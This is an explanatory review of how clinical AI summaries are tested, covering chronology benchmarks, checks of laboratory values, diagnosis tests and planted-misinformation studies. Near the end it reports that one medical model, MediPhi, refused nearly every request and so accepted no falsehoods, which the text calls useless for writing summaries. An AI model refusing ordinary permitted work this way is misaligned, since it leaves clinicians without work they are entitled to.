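Researchers were scoring chronology long before large language models. *Evaluating temporal relations in clinical text*, by Sun, Rumshisky and Uzuner, reports that 18 teams took part in a 2012 competition on temporal relations in discharge summaries, run by the American i2b2 project. The competition used 310 anonymised summaries, 190 for training and 120 for testing. *Knowledge-rich temporal relation identification and classification in clinical notes* describes labels that tie an event to a time, such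 as a discharge to "postoperative day 3", and labels that put two events in order.

The organisers' seven types of relation reduce to before, after and overlap. Overlap is useful for anything that lasts. For example, the invented patient took ibuprofen from 4 to 6 March, which overlaps with the high creatinine of 5 March.

The standard score for extracted relations is F1. It combines precision (the share of the model's relations that are right) with recall (the share of the key's relations that the model found):

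F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the key contains all ten "before" relations for the invented patient, the timeline with the swap has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.9. The timeline without the high creatinine has a precision of 1 but contains only six of the ten relations, so its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. F1 therefore penalises the omission, which tau ignores, but the swap lowers it by only 0.1 even though it reverses cause and effect.

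"Before" could mean an hour or ten years, so newer tests use actual times. Noroozizadeh and Weiss had clinicians date 3,229 events in 40 published case reports of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Text Knows What, Tables Know When*, did the same with 40 real discharge summaries and tested newer open models, which anyone can download. The table shows results from the text alone.

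| Model | Material | Events matched | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Case reports | 93% | 0.965 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Case reports | 79% | 0.892 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Case reports | 76% | 0.908 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Discharge summaries | 39% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Discharge summaries | 49% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 | Discharge summaries | 38% | 0.78 |
| GLM5 | Discharge summaries | 33% | 0.80 |

GPT-5 did very well, with a median time error of four hours, against 24 for Llama 3.3. Two clinicians who independently dated five other reports reached a concordance of only 0.912 with each other, so the answer key is uncertain at about this level. A report with 75 matched events at different times has 2,775 pairs, and a concordance of 0.965 still leaves about 97 of them in the wrong order. These errors could all come from two badly misplaced events or from many small swaps.

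DeepSeek-R1 did much worse on real hospital documents. Its score fell from 0.892 on case reports to 0.75 on discharge summaries, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and it matched half as many events. A likely reason is that case reports are edited for publication, while discharge summaries are full of abbreviations and fragments. Differences in the two studies' procedures probably don't explain the drop. Kumar and colleagues built each timeline in stages, which ordered events better than a single prompt did in their own comparison using DeepSeek V3.2. Only one expert dated the events in each summary, so it is unknown how well two experts would have agreed.

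The problem in the third row of the invented example also occurs in practice. When Noroozizadeh and Weiss removed the worked example from Llama 3.3's prompt, the model's concordance rose from 0.908 to 0.940, but the share of events it matched fell from 76% to 64%. The model probably kept the events that were easier to order.

In a real example of a misdated event, a report stated that a patient died about six months after a cancer diagnosis, but Llama 3.3 put the death at two months. It still placed the death correctly in the sequence of events. Noroozizadeh and Weiss also checked 1,517 events that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 had extracted from ten reports and found no invented ones. They conclude that the main failure in this task is often a wrong time attached to a real finding. A checker that looks only for invented facts would miss this error.

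Both studies require a time for every event, so the models have to estimate one when the text is vague. Noroozizadeh and Weiss explicitly tell them to. This requirement suits research better than patient care, because a model can score points for an estimated date that would be a hallucination if a clinical summary stated it as fact.

### Questions about long records

A discharge summary covers one hospital stay. *TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) tested models on longer histories, using academic medical centre records that covered three and a half years on average. A language model wrote the questions, which required evidence from several dates, and the answers. Three clinicians reviewed a sample of 100 and scored the answers 98 out of 100 for accuracy. An LLM judge then marked the tested models' answers.

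The models tested ranged from older medical models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model from 2024, answered 58% of the questions correctly, and 65% after extra training on similar questions. Asked about a patient's weight over the past year, Llama described a gain from more than a year earlier, although the patient had since lost weight. In another record, it reported that a patient's hearing had improved, although nothing in the record indicated this. It also gave a child's height at age eight as the height at age nine.

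Cui and colleagues also found that test questions were spread unevenly across the patient's timeline. In MedAlign, an earlier set of questions written by clinicians, 55.3% concerned the last quarter of the timeline. Questions written by a language model were mostly about the beginning and end, and neglected the middle. A model could do well on either set while missing much of what happened in the middle.

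Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, compared different ways of giving a model a patient's history. They turned the hospital records of 385 patients into dialogues between patient and clinician, and used a program to work out the answers to 6,271 questions. The trend questions asked whether a laboratory value had risen, fallen or stayed the same over two to five visits, and by how much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 47% of the trend questions correctly with the full history, 41% with a table of each visit, 34% with a short summary by another model, and 30% with no record.

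The summary was therefore hardly better than nothing for following a trend, and doubling its length did not fix this. This is worrying because clinicians who read a summary instead of the record depend on it for trends. But this was a general 500-token summary written before anyone knew the questions, and a hospital tool with a prompt about trends might do better. Sonnet may also have had an advantage, because it had written most of the dialogues. GPT-4o mini scored lower with the full history (26%) than without it (33%), presumably because some trends are common enough to guess.

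All of these tests score timelines or answers rather than finished summaries. Wrenn and colleagues found misplaced events in finished summaries, where a connecting word such as "then" can reverse the order of events.

### Why time is hard

Clinical notes often give relative times, such as "three weeks ago". A reader can't date the phrase without knowing when the note was written, and it becomes wrong when someone copies it into a later note. *Temporal disambiguation of relative temporal expressions in clinical texts* describes a separate test set for relative, implicit and vague expressions, drawn from the i2b2 summaries. In *Leveraging electronic health records for atrial fibrillation cohort generation*, a study of Spanish discharge reports, a small Google model handled time well, especially when it received the date a disease began rather than an interval between events.

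A model must work out the timing of some events in several steps. To date the death in the cancer case, a model had to find the date of the diagnosis and add six months. An error in the diagnosis date carries over to the date of death.

The date may also be far from the event in the text. Bannour, Assié and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*, asked four open models to find the dates of symptoms and diagnoses in French hospital notes. For symptoms and other clinical signs, one model, Qwen2.5, reached an F1 of 0.82 when the date was within about 100 characters of the event, but 0.29 to 0.36 when it was more than 2,000 characters away, or roughly a page. The models in *PMOA-TTS* (2025), another test on case reports, dated events near the patient's arrival well and did worse on events further away in time.

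Every row in a laboratory table has a timestamp, so Kumar and colleagues tried to improve their models' chronology by giving them matching rows from the tables. Concordance rose slightly for four of the six models, but with only 40 summaries the gains could be due to chance. The effect was small partly because 35.1% of the events in the text had no counterpart in the tables. Symptoms, for example, are often recorded only in the notes.

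Timestamps can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues point out that they may record when someone ordered a test, took the sample, released the result or wrote it down. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00, the patient takes the first ibuprofen tablet at 10:00 and the laboratory reports the creatinine at noon. A timeline based on the reporting time puts the test after the drug. All the timestamps are correct, but this order is wrong for judging the drug's effect, because the blood shows how the kidneys were working before the patient took it.

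Simultaneous events are difficult both for models and for the people who write the answer keys. A study by He and colleagues tested four models on 3,166 reports of possible side effects of COVID-19 vaccines. The reports were only about 100 words long, and the models were given the list of symptoms to put in order. In a single pass, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reproduced the whole sequence in 37.8% of reports, with a tau-b of about 0.55. All four models tended to merge stages that the answer key kept separate.

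But the answer key may be too strict. GPT-4o mini drafted it, and two human reviewers left 80% of its timelines unchanged. In one example, the report dates a patient's insomnia to 20 February 2021 and then lists a muscle problem, shingles and memory loss, all under "Feb 2021". The key puts these three in the order the report mentions them. GPT-4.1 at first grouped shingles and memory loss together and so failed, although nothing in the published extract shows which came first. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous text.

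### A cough that began before the drug

Models can also get chronology wrong when the text is short and the order is clear. Peter Farag, an internal medicine specialist, wrote a vignette about a woman with asthma and recent weight gain who starts coughing. At a later check-up, she forgets to mention the cough, and her doctor diagnoses high blood pressure and prescribes enalapril. The model had to find the trigger of the cough and ask questions until it was confident.

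Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug well known for causing a dry cough, but it can't have caused this cough because the cough came first. Farag's answer was silent reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat without causing heartburn.

*The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) reports the results. In September 2025, all eight models attributed the cough to enalapril, none asked a question, and some advised stopping the drug. In March 2026, Farag tried 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was always right, Grok 4.20 was sometimes right, and the other 11, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were always wrong.

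In one of the earlier failures, Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose" but still blamed enalapril. It would have scored full marks on a test of ordering. The model stated the correct sequence but did not use it when assigning the cause, perhaps because its training data so often linked the drug with a cough.

A single vignette can prove that this failure exists and that many models shared it, but not how often it happens with other drugs or in real records. The write-up is also an informal one by the founder of a health AI company, and the number of runs is clear only for Grok. Farag ran Grok 40 times, and Polevikov gives success rates of 2.5% for answers that took under 33 seconds and 97.5% for slower ones. These cannot both be success rates from 40 runs in total, because each percentage would need about 40 runs of its own.

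The vignette also tests more than the order of events. That order is enough to rule out enalapril, but choosing reflux requires a guess because asthma can also cause a cough. A fairer test would use pairs of vignettes that differ only in whether the cough began before or after the first tablet, and would score only whether the model lists the drug as a possible cause. A model that always lists enalapril would then get half the vignettes right.

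## Scored tests of reading laboratory values

A model can copy a laboratory value correctly and still misread it, just as Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the cough before the drug in time but still named the drug as its cause. To read a value, the model has to find the right result, copy its number and unit, attach the right date, compare it with the reference range, describe how it changed and say what it means for the patient.

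Laboratory results suit scored tests well because a program can check most statements about them against the laboratory table, without a clinician.

### Six skills and their errors

The invented kidney patient had a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL on 3 March, 1.6 on 5 March and 1.1 on 9 March. The reference range was 0.7 to 1.3. Each statement below shows an error in one skill.

| Skill | Faulty statement | Check that would catch it |
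|---|---|---|
| Finding the right result | "The latest creatinine was 1.6 mg/dL" | Sort the creatinine results by time and take the last one |
| Copying the number and unit | "Creatinine reached 1.6 µmol/L" | Convert both values to the same unit, then compare |
| Attaching the date | "Creatinine was 1.6 mg/dL on 3 March" | Require test, value, unit and date to match a single row |
| Judging against the range | "A creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL is normal" | Work out the label again from the range |
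| Describing the trend | "Creatinine was stable from 3 to 9 March" | Compare each result with the next |
| Saying what it means | "There was no sign of kidney injury" | Apply a clinical criterion or ask a clinician |

The trend check has to include the results between the first and last values. A program that compared only those two would find a difference of 0.1 and might accept "stable", although creatinine rose by 60% and then fell by almost a third.

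Doctors have a numerical criterion for the last row. The usual definition of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, includes a creatinine rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. This patient's creatinine rose by 0.6 mg/dL in two days. The record gives no clock times, so the samples could be slightly more than 48 hours apart, but the patient also meets the definition's alternative criterion, a rise to 1.5 times the starting value within a week. The later value of 1.1 shows recovery.

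A program can apply this criterion, but it can't decide whether ibuprofen caused the injury or what the doctor should do next. Researchers usually test that kind of interpretation with written cases. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, a blinded comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 100 cases, found that unsafe recommendations were infrequent. All the cases came from one textbook, so they were tidier than real records.

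### Matching a statement to the laboratory table

A program has to find the right row before it can check a number, and test names are unreliable for this. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that counted a patient's haemoglobin tests by searching for the word "hemoglobin". It found three, but one was a different test with the same word in its label. Searching by the hospital's code for the test would have given the correct answer of two.

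Looking up measurements by code can also fail. In another example from the same study, a model searched for a patient's respiratory rate under an international code, but the hospital had stored it under a local one, so the model concluded that no such measurement existed. A scoring program that relied on the wrong code would make the same mistake and mark a true statement as invented.

A scoring program has to convert units before it compares values. Multiplying a creatinine value in mg/dL by 88.4 gives the value in µmol/L, so 1.6 mg/dL is about 141 µmol/L. If the record gives 1.6 mg/dL, a program that compares only the numbers would reject a correct summary that gives 141 µmol/L and accept one that gives 1.6 µmol/L, which is 88 times too low. The reference range needs the same conversion, because a creatinine of 141 µmol/L would appear to be more than 100 times the upper limit if that limit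 were left as 1.3 mg/dL.

Even laboratory tables do not all use the same units. *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) used electrocardiograms to predict laboratory abnormalities in patients from two hospital datasets. To make the results comparable, it had to divide some values for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, by 10 and some for D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, by 1,000.

The program also needs a rule for how close a number must be to the correct one. MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculations from patient notes, accepts answers within 5%. That margin would be far too wide for a copied value. A normal sodium is roughly 135 to 145 mmol/L, and 5% either side of 140 is 133 to 147, so a summary could report a normal sodium as low or high and still pass.

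In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) replaced the 5% margin with ordinary rounding and had a language model check the formula, the values taken from the note and the arithmetic separately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. The two figures do not show how much of the drop came from the stricter rounding and how much from correct answers reached by faulty steps. They also removed 108 of the 1,048 cases as faulty or outdated, so about a tenth of the original answer key was unreliable.

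All these checks start from a statement in the summary, so they can't catch omissions, such as a missing creatinine of 1.6 or the lactate result that a model left out in the study by Kim and colleagues. A program that starts from the table can easily find every abnormal result, but seriously ill patients have many slightly abnormal results, and a summary that listed them all would be useless. Someone has to decide which ones belong in the answer key.

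### An early test with the reference range supplied

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the best-known tests of this kind. The researchers used the MIMIC records of 2,400 real patients who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain. All had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. Because the data-use rules barred sending the records to outside companies, the researchers tested only models they could download, all based on Llama 2 from 2023.

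In the laboratory part, a model received each result with its reference range and had to classify the result as below, within or above that range. Hager and colleagues point out that anyone who can read numbers should get all of these right.

| Model | Low results labelled correctly | High results labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

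Two of the models did worse than chance on one kind of abnormal result, since random guessing among the three labels would be right a third of the time. Diagnosis generally improved when the researchers removed all normal results from the input.

Hager and colleagues also changed the order of the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports without changing their content. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy in diagnosing pancreatitis varied by up to 18 percentage points depending on the order, and the best order differed between diseases. The experiment measured only diagnosis, so it does not show whether the order also affected how often the models misread individual results.

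The test did not cover trends. If a patient had the same lab test several times, the researchers kept only the first result, to show the patient's condition before treatment. For the invented patient, they would have kept the creatinine of 1.0 and dropped the 1.6.

These models are now obsolete and could read only about 2,400 words at a time, so their scores are weak evidence of how a summary tool performs in December 2026. The test is still useful because it is cheap, its answers are beyond dispute, and a hospital could run it on its own laboratory results before buying a tool.

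### The same numbers in tables and in notes

Newer models rarely fail to find a number, but they have more trouble comparing or counting several numbers, especially when these are scattered through notes. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested this by giving 17 models the same measurements in three formats: a structured list with labelled fields, a fixed sentence reused for each set of measurements, and varied wording taken from real patient notes.

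The measurements were vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, from 200 patients with up to 50 sets each. Vital signs are simpler than laboratory results because there are fewer kinds and their units vary less. The questions asked a model to find a value, do a calculation, give the time when a value was highest or first crossed a threshold, or count how often something happened. The paper gives a total of 1,624 questions, although its breakdown by task adds up to 1,424. The results for GPT-5, released in 2025, were:

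| Task | Structured list | Fixed sentences | Note-style text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Calculate | 97.3% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Compare values over time | 86.7% | 84.8% | 72.2% |
| Count occurrences | 78.6% | 79.6% | 62.2% |

The fixed sentences did not increase errors, so prose itself is not the problem. In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature of these sentences at a time. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the additional counting errors, while changes in punctuation or in the order of the measurements made almost no difference. Units help the model identify what a number refers to, and doctors writing in a hurry often leave them out.

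Part of the drop for note-style text may come from errors in the text itself. The researchers checked 100 samples by hand and found 96 correct. If each sample was a single set of measurements, a patient with 20 sets would have a better than even chance of at least one mistake in the input. Such a mistake would hardly affect finding one value, but it could change a count. The experiment with abbreviations and units does not have this weakness because it used the fixed sentences.

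Newer models and medically trained models did not always do better. GPT-4.1 mini, which is older and smaller than GPT-5, beat it on comparing and counting in all three formats. Google's MedGemma found 97.5% of values in the structured list but answered only 1.6% of the comparison questions correctly, against 63.5% for the general model it was built from. A score that close to zero may reflect trouble giving the answer in the required form as well as trouble with the comparison.

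The scoring program also removed units from the answers before marking them. This rarely matters for vital signs, but in a test of laboratory values, an answer such as "1.6 µmol/L" would pass even if the unit was wrong.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) tested models on free-text reports of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. It gave separate scores for detecting that a report contained a measurement and for extracting the correct number. This is a better method for free text than a single score, which would not show whether a model missed values or changed them.

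### Querying the database

A full hospital record is often too long to give to a model at once. In the data Lee and colleagues used, the average patient's record came to about 3 million tokens in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. One alternative is to let the model request the results it needs, and perhaps write a short program to process them.

Lee and colleagues tested models with 2,931 questions about individual patients, based on questions collected from hospital staff. The largest group concerned observations, which include laboratory results, vital signs and other measurements. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, answered 0.7% of these correctly when it could only fetch and read data, and 36.8% when it could also write and run code. It fetched a similar share of the relevant results in both cases, 61% and 64%, so the gain came from how it used them.

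Code probably helped because it can search a patient's whole list of observations without the model having to read it. The retrieval tool returned all the observations at once, and only about one in 40 was relevant. Such a list could easily exceed the 32,000-token limit that the researchers set for every model. A model with a higher limit might therefore need code less, although it would still have to pick out the few relevant results.

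About a quarter of the questions had no matching data, so the correct answer was that none existed. o4-mini got 9% of these right without code and 74% with it. The same problem arises whenever the prompt for a summary tool asks for a result that nobody measured.

*EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder questions. The models could send up to 50 queries or short programs to a database of 365,000 patients, and only an exact answer counted as correct. For one question, the models had to find the lowest haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) during a patient's second admission. The table shows the share of correct answers on laboratory questions, including those about tests for microbes.

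| Model | One patient | Many patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 91% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 19% |

The single-patient column matters most for summaries, and the best models did well there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did only slightly better than the much older GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't explain why. Faulty questions probably account for few of the errors, because reviewers checked 500 of the 954 questions that GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude all failed and judged 95% of them valid.

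The remaining errors are hard to notice because a wrong query usually still returns a plausible number. Qiao and colleagues analysed the failures of Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 on questions of all kinds and traced about 30% to the wrong code for a test, drug or diagnosis. The models were also inconsistent. On a sample drawn from the full set of questions, the strongest models answered about 62% correctly in a single run, but fewer than 53% correctly in all four runs.

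Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a patient's latest result on one of 11 laboratory tests. GPT-4o mini was right 42.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54.5%. Both reached 100% after the researchers told them to sort the results by date, so the models could already read the values but had often picked the wrong one.

Even with sorting, the models made many errors on the other tasks. Asked for an average over 24 hours, GPT-4o mini was right 28% of the time and Claude 64%. When they had to judge whether a value was abnormal and order treatment if necessary, the rates were 32% and 38%. The treatment task also required a correctly written order, so a model could judge the value correctly and still fail. The paper calls its results "projected" without explaining the word, so they may not all be direct measurements.

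The answer key may itself contain errors. Mantravadi and colleagues describe potassium values of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL as borderline and criticise models for calling them "not low". But American hospitals report potassium in mEq/L, and 2.0 mEq/L would be dangerously low. The numbers and the unit fit magnesium much better, and these values would usually be normal for magnesium, so the models were right if the researchers mixed up the two tests.

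Code also helps when the numbers come from notes. Wang, Xia and colleagues gave models the relevant medical formulas and ran the calculations as Python programs. Accuracy on questions that required an equation rose from 43.9% to 64.4% for GPT-4o and from 43.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The method introduced formulas and code at the same time, so these figures do not show how much each contributed. Running the calculation in code also can't correct a value that the model took from the wrong day's note.

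### Choosing which results to include

In nearly all of these tests, the question specifies which laboratory result to read, whereas a summary tool has to choose which results to include. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) tested this kind of choice directly in *Synthetic Hospital*. They built records for 1,268 fictional patients from medical exam questions, so they knew which findings each record contained and which were important. The findings included symptoms, drugs and laboratory results, but they reported no separate score for laboratory results.

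The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an F1 of 0.55 for the findings in its summaries. Park and colleagues describe this as missing roughly half of the clinically relevant findings, but seven physicians who summarised 13 of the patients averaged only 0.05. The physicians probably scored low because they wrote short summaries and the answer key was long, with 20 key findings for one patient, not because they overlooked almost everything that mattered. The score therefore measures completeness more than good selection, so a model that missed half the list did not necessarily miss half of what a doctor needed.

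Park and colleagues also compared ways of giving a model the record. GPT-5.3 scored 0.34 on summaries when it received the relevant parts of the record directly, but 0.14 when it had to search for them with tools. Part of the drop came from runs that ended without a usable answer, which counted as zero. When the task was to list the patient's diagnoses, searching raised the score from 0.71 to 0.84.

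A query tool therefore works well for a specific question, such as the highest creatinine during an admission, provided the model can run code and uses the right laboratory test code. It is less suited to finding out what a summary should mention, because the model must first select which tests to look up. If the invented patient's notes never mentioned the kidneys, a model might not request creatinine.

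## Tests of whether a stated diagnosis is supported

A program can check a creatinine value against one row of a table. A diagnosis is harder to check because a clinician infers it from many results, symptoms and past events. A test can check whether the diagnosis is correct, whether the record documents it, or whether the evidence in the record justifies it. Many tests don't separate these questions, although their answers can differ.

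### Correct, documented and justified

A diagnosis is correct if the patient has the disease. It is documented if a clinician has entered it in the record as an established diagnosis, and justified if the findings in the record meet the accepted criteria. The table applies these three tests to "chronic kidney disease" in four versions of the invented patient's record.

| Contents of the record | Correct? | Documented? | Justified? |
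|---|---|---|---|
| The five original entries | Unknown | No | No |
| The five entries and a diagnosis copied from another patient's chart | Probably not | Yes | No |
| The five entries and four months of high albumin in the urine | Almost certainly | No | Yes |
| The same urine results and a kidney specialist's diagnosis | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |

Albumin is a blood protein that healthy kidneys mostly keep out of the urine, so four months of high results are evidence of lasting kidney damage.

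If a summary states chronic kidney disease as fact, it adds an unsupported diagnosis only for the first record. For the second, it repeats a mistake already in the record. For the third, it draws a sound conclusion that no clinician has written down. Hospitals could reasonably disagree about whether they want a summary tool to do that. A more cautious summary could report the urine results and note that they meet the criteria.

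Checking whether a diagnosis is documented, justified or correct requires a different method for each. A program can search the record for a documented diagnosis, but it has to distinguish "chronic kidney disease" from "no sign of chronic kidney disease" and "mother had chronic kidney disease". Deciding whether a diagnosis is justified requires a clinical criterion or a clinician's judgement. Whether the diagnosis is correct may depend on information outside the record, such as the result of a later test.

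### Diagnostic puzzles and hidden codes

AI systems have become very good at diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

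Performance on these puzzles does not establish whether a system's summaries would contain unsupported diagnoses. Each puzzle has a known answer, so the system has to name a disease to score. A summary tool can't order a urine test, and for many patients it should not add any diagnosis. A model that guesses well from thin evidence could do well on the puzzles and still fill summaries with diagnoses that nobody had made. Some of the guesses would be correct, but the reader couldn't tell which. Kim and colleagues' diagnosis task had the same limitation because it asked for a possible diagnosis.

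*EHRBench* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from hospital records, which seems closer to what a summary tool does. The records came from two versions of MIMIC and a private dataset from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. For the diagnosis task, the researchers took the list of diagnoses coded for one hospital stay, hid one and asked a model to pick it from four to six options. A medical language model had proposed the link between the hidden disease and the others, and the researchers kept the link only if a database of findings from PubMed abstracts supported it. They used the same database to remove options that were meant to be wrong but could also be right.

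GPT-5.2 answered 72.0% of the diagnosis questions correctly, the most of the 31 models. The average was 55.0%. Two small medical models, Med42 and UltraMedical, scored 33.5% and 19.1%. Llama 3 8B, a general model of the same size, scored 44.6%.

The test treats whichever diagnosis the hospital coded as correct. Hospitals assign these codes for billing, often only at discharge. The model is given only the patient's other diagnoses and no laboratory results, so it can't check whether the evidence justifies its answer and has to rely on knowledge of which diseases tend to occur together.

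Xie and colleagues give the example of inferring chronic kidney disease in a patient with type 2 diabetes and diabetic nephropathy. That inference is sound because diabetic nephropathy is itself lasting kidney damage. But the test rewards a model for adding a likely disease that is missing from the list, which is risky in a summary. None of the options lets a model answer that the list does not establish any further diagnosis. *EHRBench* therefore tests medical knowledge, and a model with a high score could make many unsupported diagnoses or few.

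### Planting a false detail

Planted-error tests check whether a model accepts false information. Researchers insert one false detail into a realistic case, ask a model to analyse the case, and count how often the answer repeats the detail as true or builds on it. For the invented patient, they might add "serum velatin raised", although no such test exists. The model would fail if it took the raised velatin as a sign of kidney damage and pass if it questioned the term. In most studies, it would also pass if it ignored the term.

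An advantage of this method is that the researchers know the detail is false. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. Any substantive claim a model made about these nonexistent things was therefore unsupported, so nobody had to debate whether it was correct.

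In *Detection, Diagnosis, and Explanation*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented CMHE, a Chinese test built from 42,198 items. It was an early benchmark of resistance to misleading information. In one part, a model had to judge whether a doctor's reply contained false information. Half of the 2,000 replies were faulty, and the researchers treated the other half as sound. The three medical models they tested, now obsolete, were better at noticing faulty logic than false medical claims.

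CMHE also included a diagnosis task, which gave credit at three levels of the International Classification of Diseases, from a broad chapter down to a specific category. This sensibly allows for different names for one disease, but it can be too generous. Acute kidney failure and chronic kidney disease are in the same chapter and group, so a model that answered "chronic kidney disease" for a patient with acute kidney failure would still get credit at the two broader levels.

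The best-known planted-error test in medicine comes from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and was published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. The researchers tested six models on 300 fictional cases (Medical Economics, *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation*, 2025). Each case contained one made-up disease, symptom or test (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*). The researchers ran the cases twice, the second time with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

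The same team later repeated the experiment with GPT-5 and compared its results with GPT-4o's (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). The table gives the share of answers that accepted the false detail or elaborated on it.

| Model | Without the caution | With the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six original models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

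Of the original six models, GPT-4o did best and a small version of DeepSeek did worst, accepting 82.7% of the falsehoods. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, had no real effect. The caution cut the average error rate by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half, though Eyal Klang, a senior member of the team, said it cut errors "nearly in half".

Without the caution, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, but with the caution it accepted only about one falsehood in 13. Most likely, GPT-5 could usually recognise a false detail but did not question it unless prompted to. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) similarly reports that models complied with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to see the flaw.

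Another possible explanation is that the caution made GPT-5 flag everything as doubtful. Every case in the original test contained a falsehood, so a model that flagged any unusual term would score very well. The test could not measure how often the caution leads a model to flag a rare but real disease. CMHE avoided this problem in its detection task because half of the replies counted as sound. Before adding such a caution to a summary tool, a hospital should try it on records without planted errors and count how many true findings the model flags.

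### False advice in real discharge notes

In February 2026, the group published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, this time using some real records. It covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to a *Lancet* text reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports nine models and more than a million prompts, and does not explain the difference.

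In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real MIMIC discharge notes. One of these recommendations was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. The researchers also used 140 health myths from public forums and a set of simulated cases. The basic prompt told the models to look for medically incorrect or fabricated information, so they had more warning than they would have when writing a summary, which the researchers did not ask them to do.

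Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in the discharge notes, but only 8.9% of the forum myths. Across all the material, GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25%. The 46.1% is an average that weights every model equally, so it probably overstates the problem for the large models that hospitals are likely to use.

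Klang concludes that the way a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The comparison between notes and forums does not establish this because the two sources contained different falsehoods. One discharge note advised the patient to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests, which sounds far more plausible than the forum posts about rectal garlic. The models also accepted few falsehoods in the simulated cases, even though physicians wrote those too.

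The researchers also made a fairer comparison, keeping the claim the same and changing only how the prompt presented it. Henry Miller, writing for Science-Based Medicine, reports that the models' acceptance rate rose only slightly, from 32% with the basic prompt to 35% when the prompt said that a senior doctor endorsed the claim. It fell to about one in eight when the prompt said that many people supported the claim.

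One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the falsehoods because it refused nearly every request, which would make it useless for writing summaries. The study shows that a model can overlook a false statement in a real hospital document. It does not show how often a model would overlook a false diagnosis, because the physicians had planted treatment advice in the notes rather than diagnoses.

### Questions about things the record lacks

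A question can also contain the falsehood. Suppose a clinician asks how the stage of the invented patient's chronic kidney disease should affect the dose of ibuprofen. The question presupposes a diagnosis that the unchanged record does not contain, so a model that gives a stage has added an unsupported diagnosis. A summary template with a required field for "stage of chronic kidney disease" could lead a model to make the same error.

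Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, tested this with 4,695 samples and 14 kinds of trap in five groups. The factual traps include invented drugs and tests, and the diagnostic ones are meant to make a model misread a finding or draw an illogical conclusion. Others are meant to make it merge unrelated findings, cite nonexistent guidelines or recommend outdated treatments. The outdated-treatment group, which has "temporal" in its name, does not test the order of events in a patient's history.

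In the dialogue half of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote conversations between users and an assistant to include the traps. In the case-report half, it left the report unchanged and wrote a misleading question about it. One report describes a 45-year-old man with blood in his urine and a history of oesophageal cancer. The question is what the tumour's "CRHI" is and how it should guide treatment, but no such index exists.

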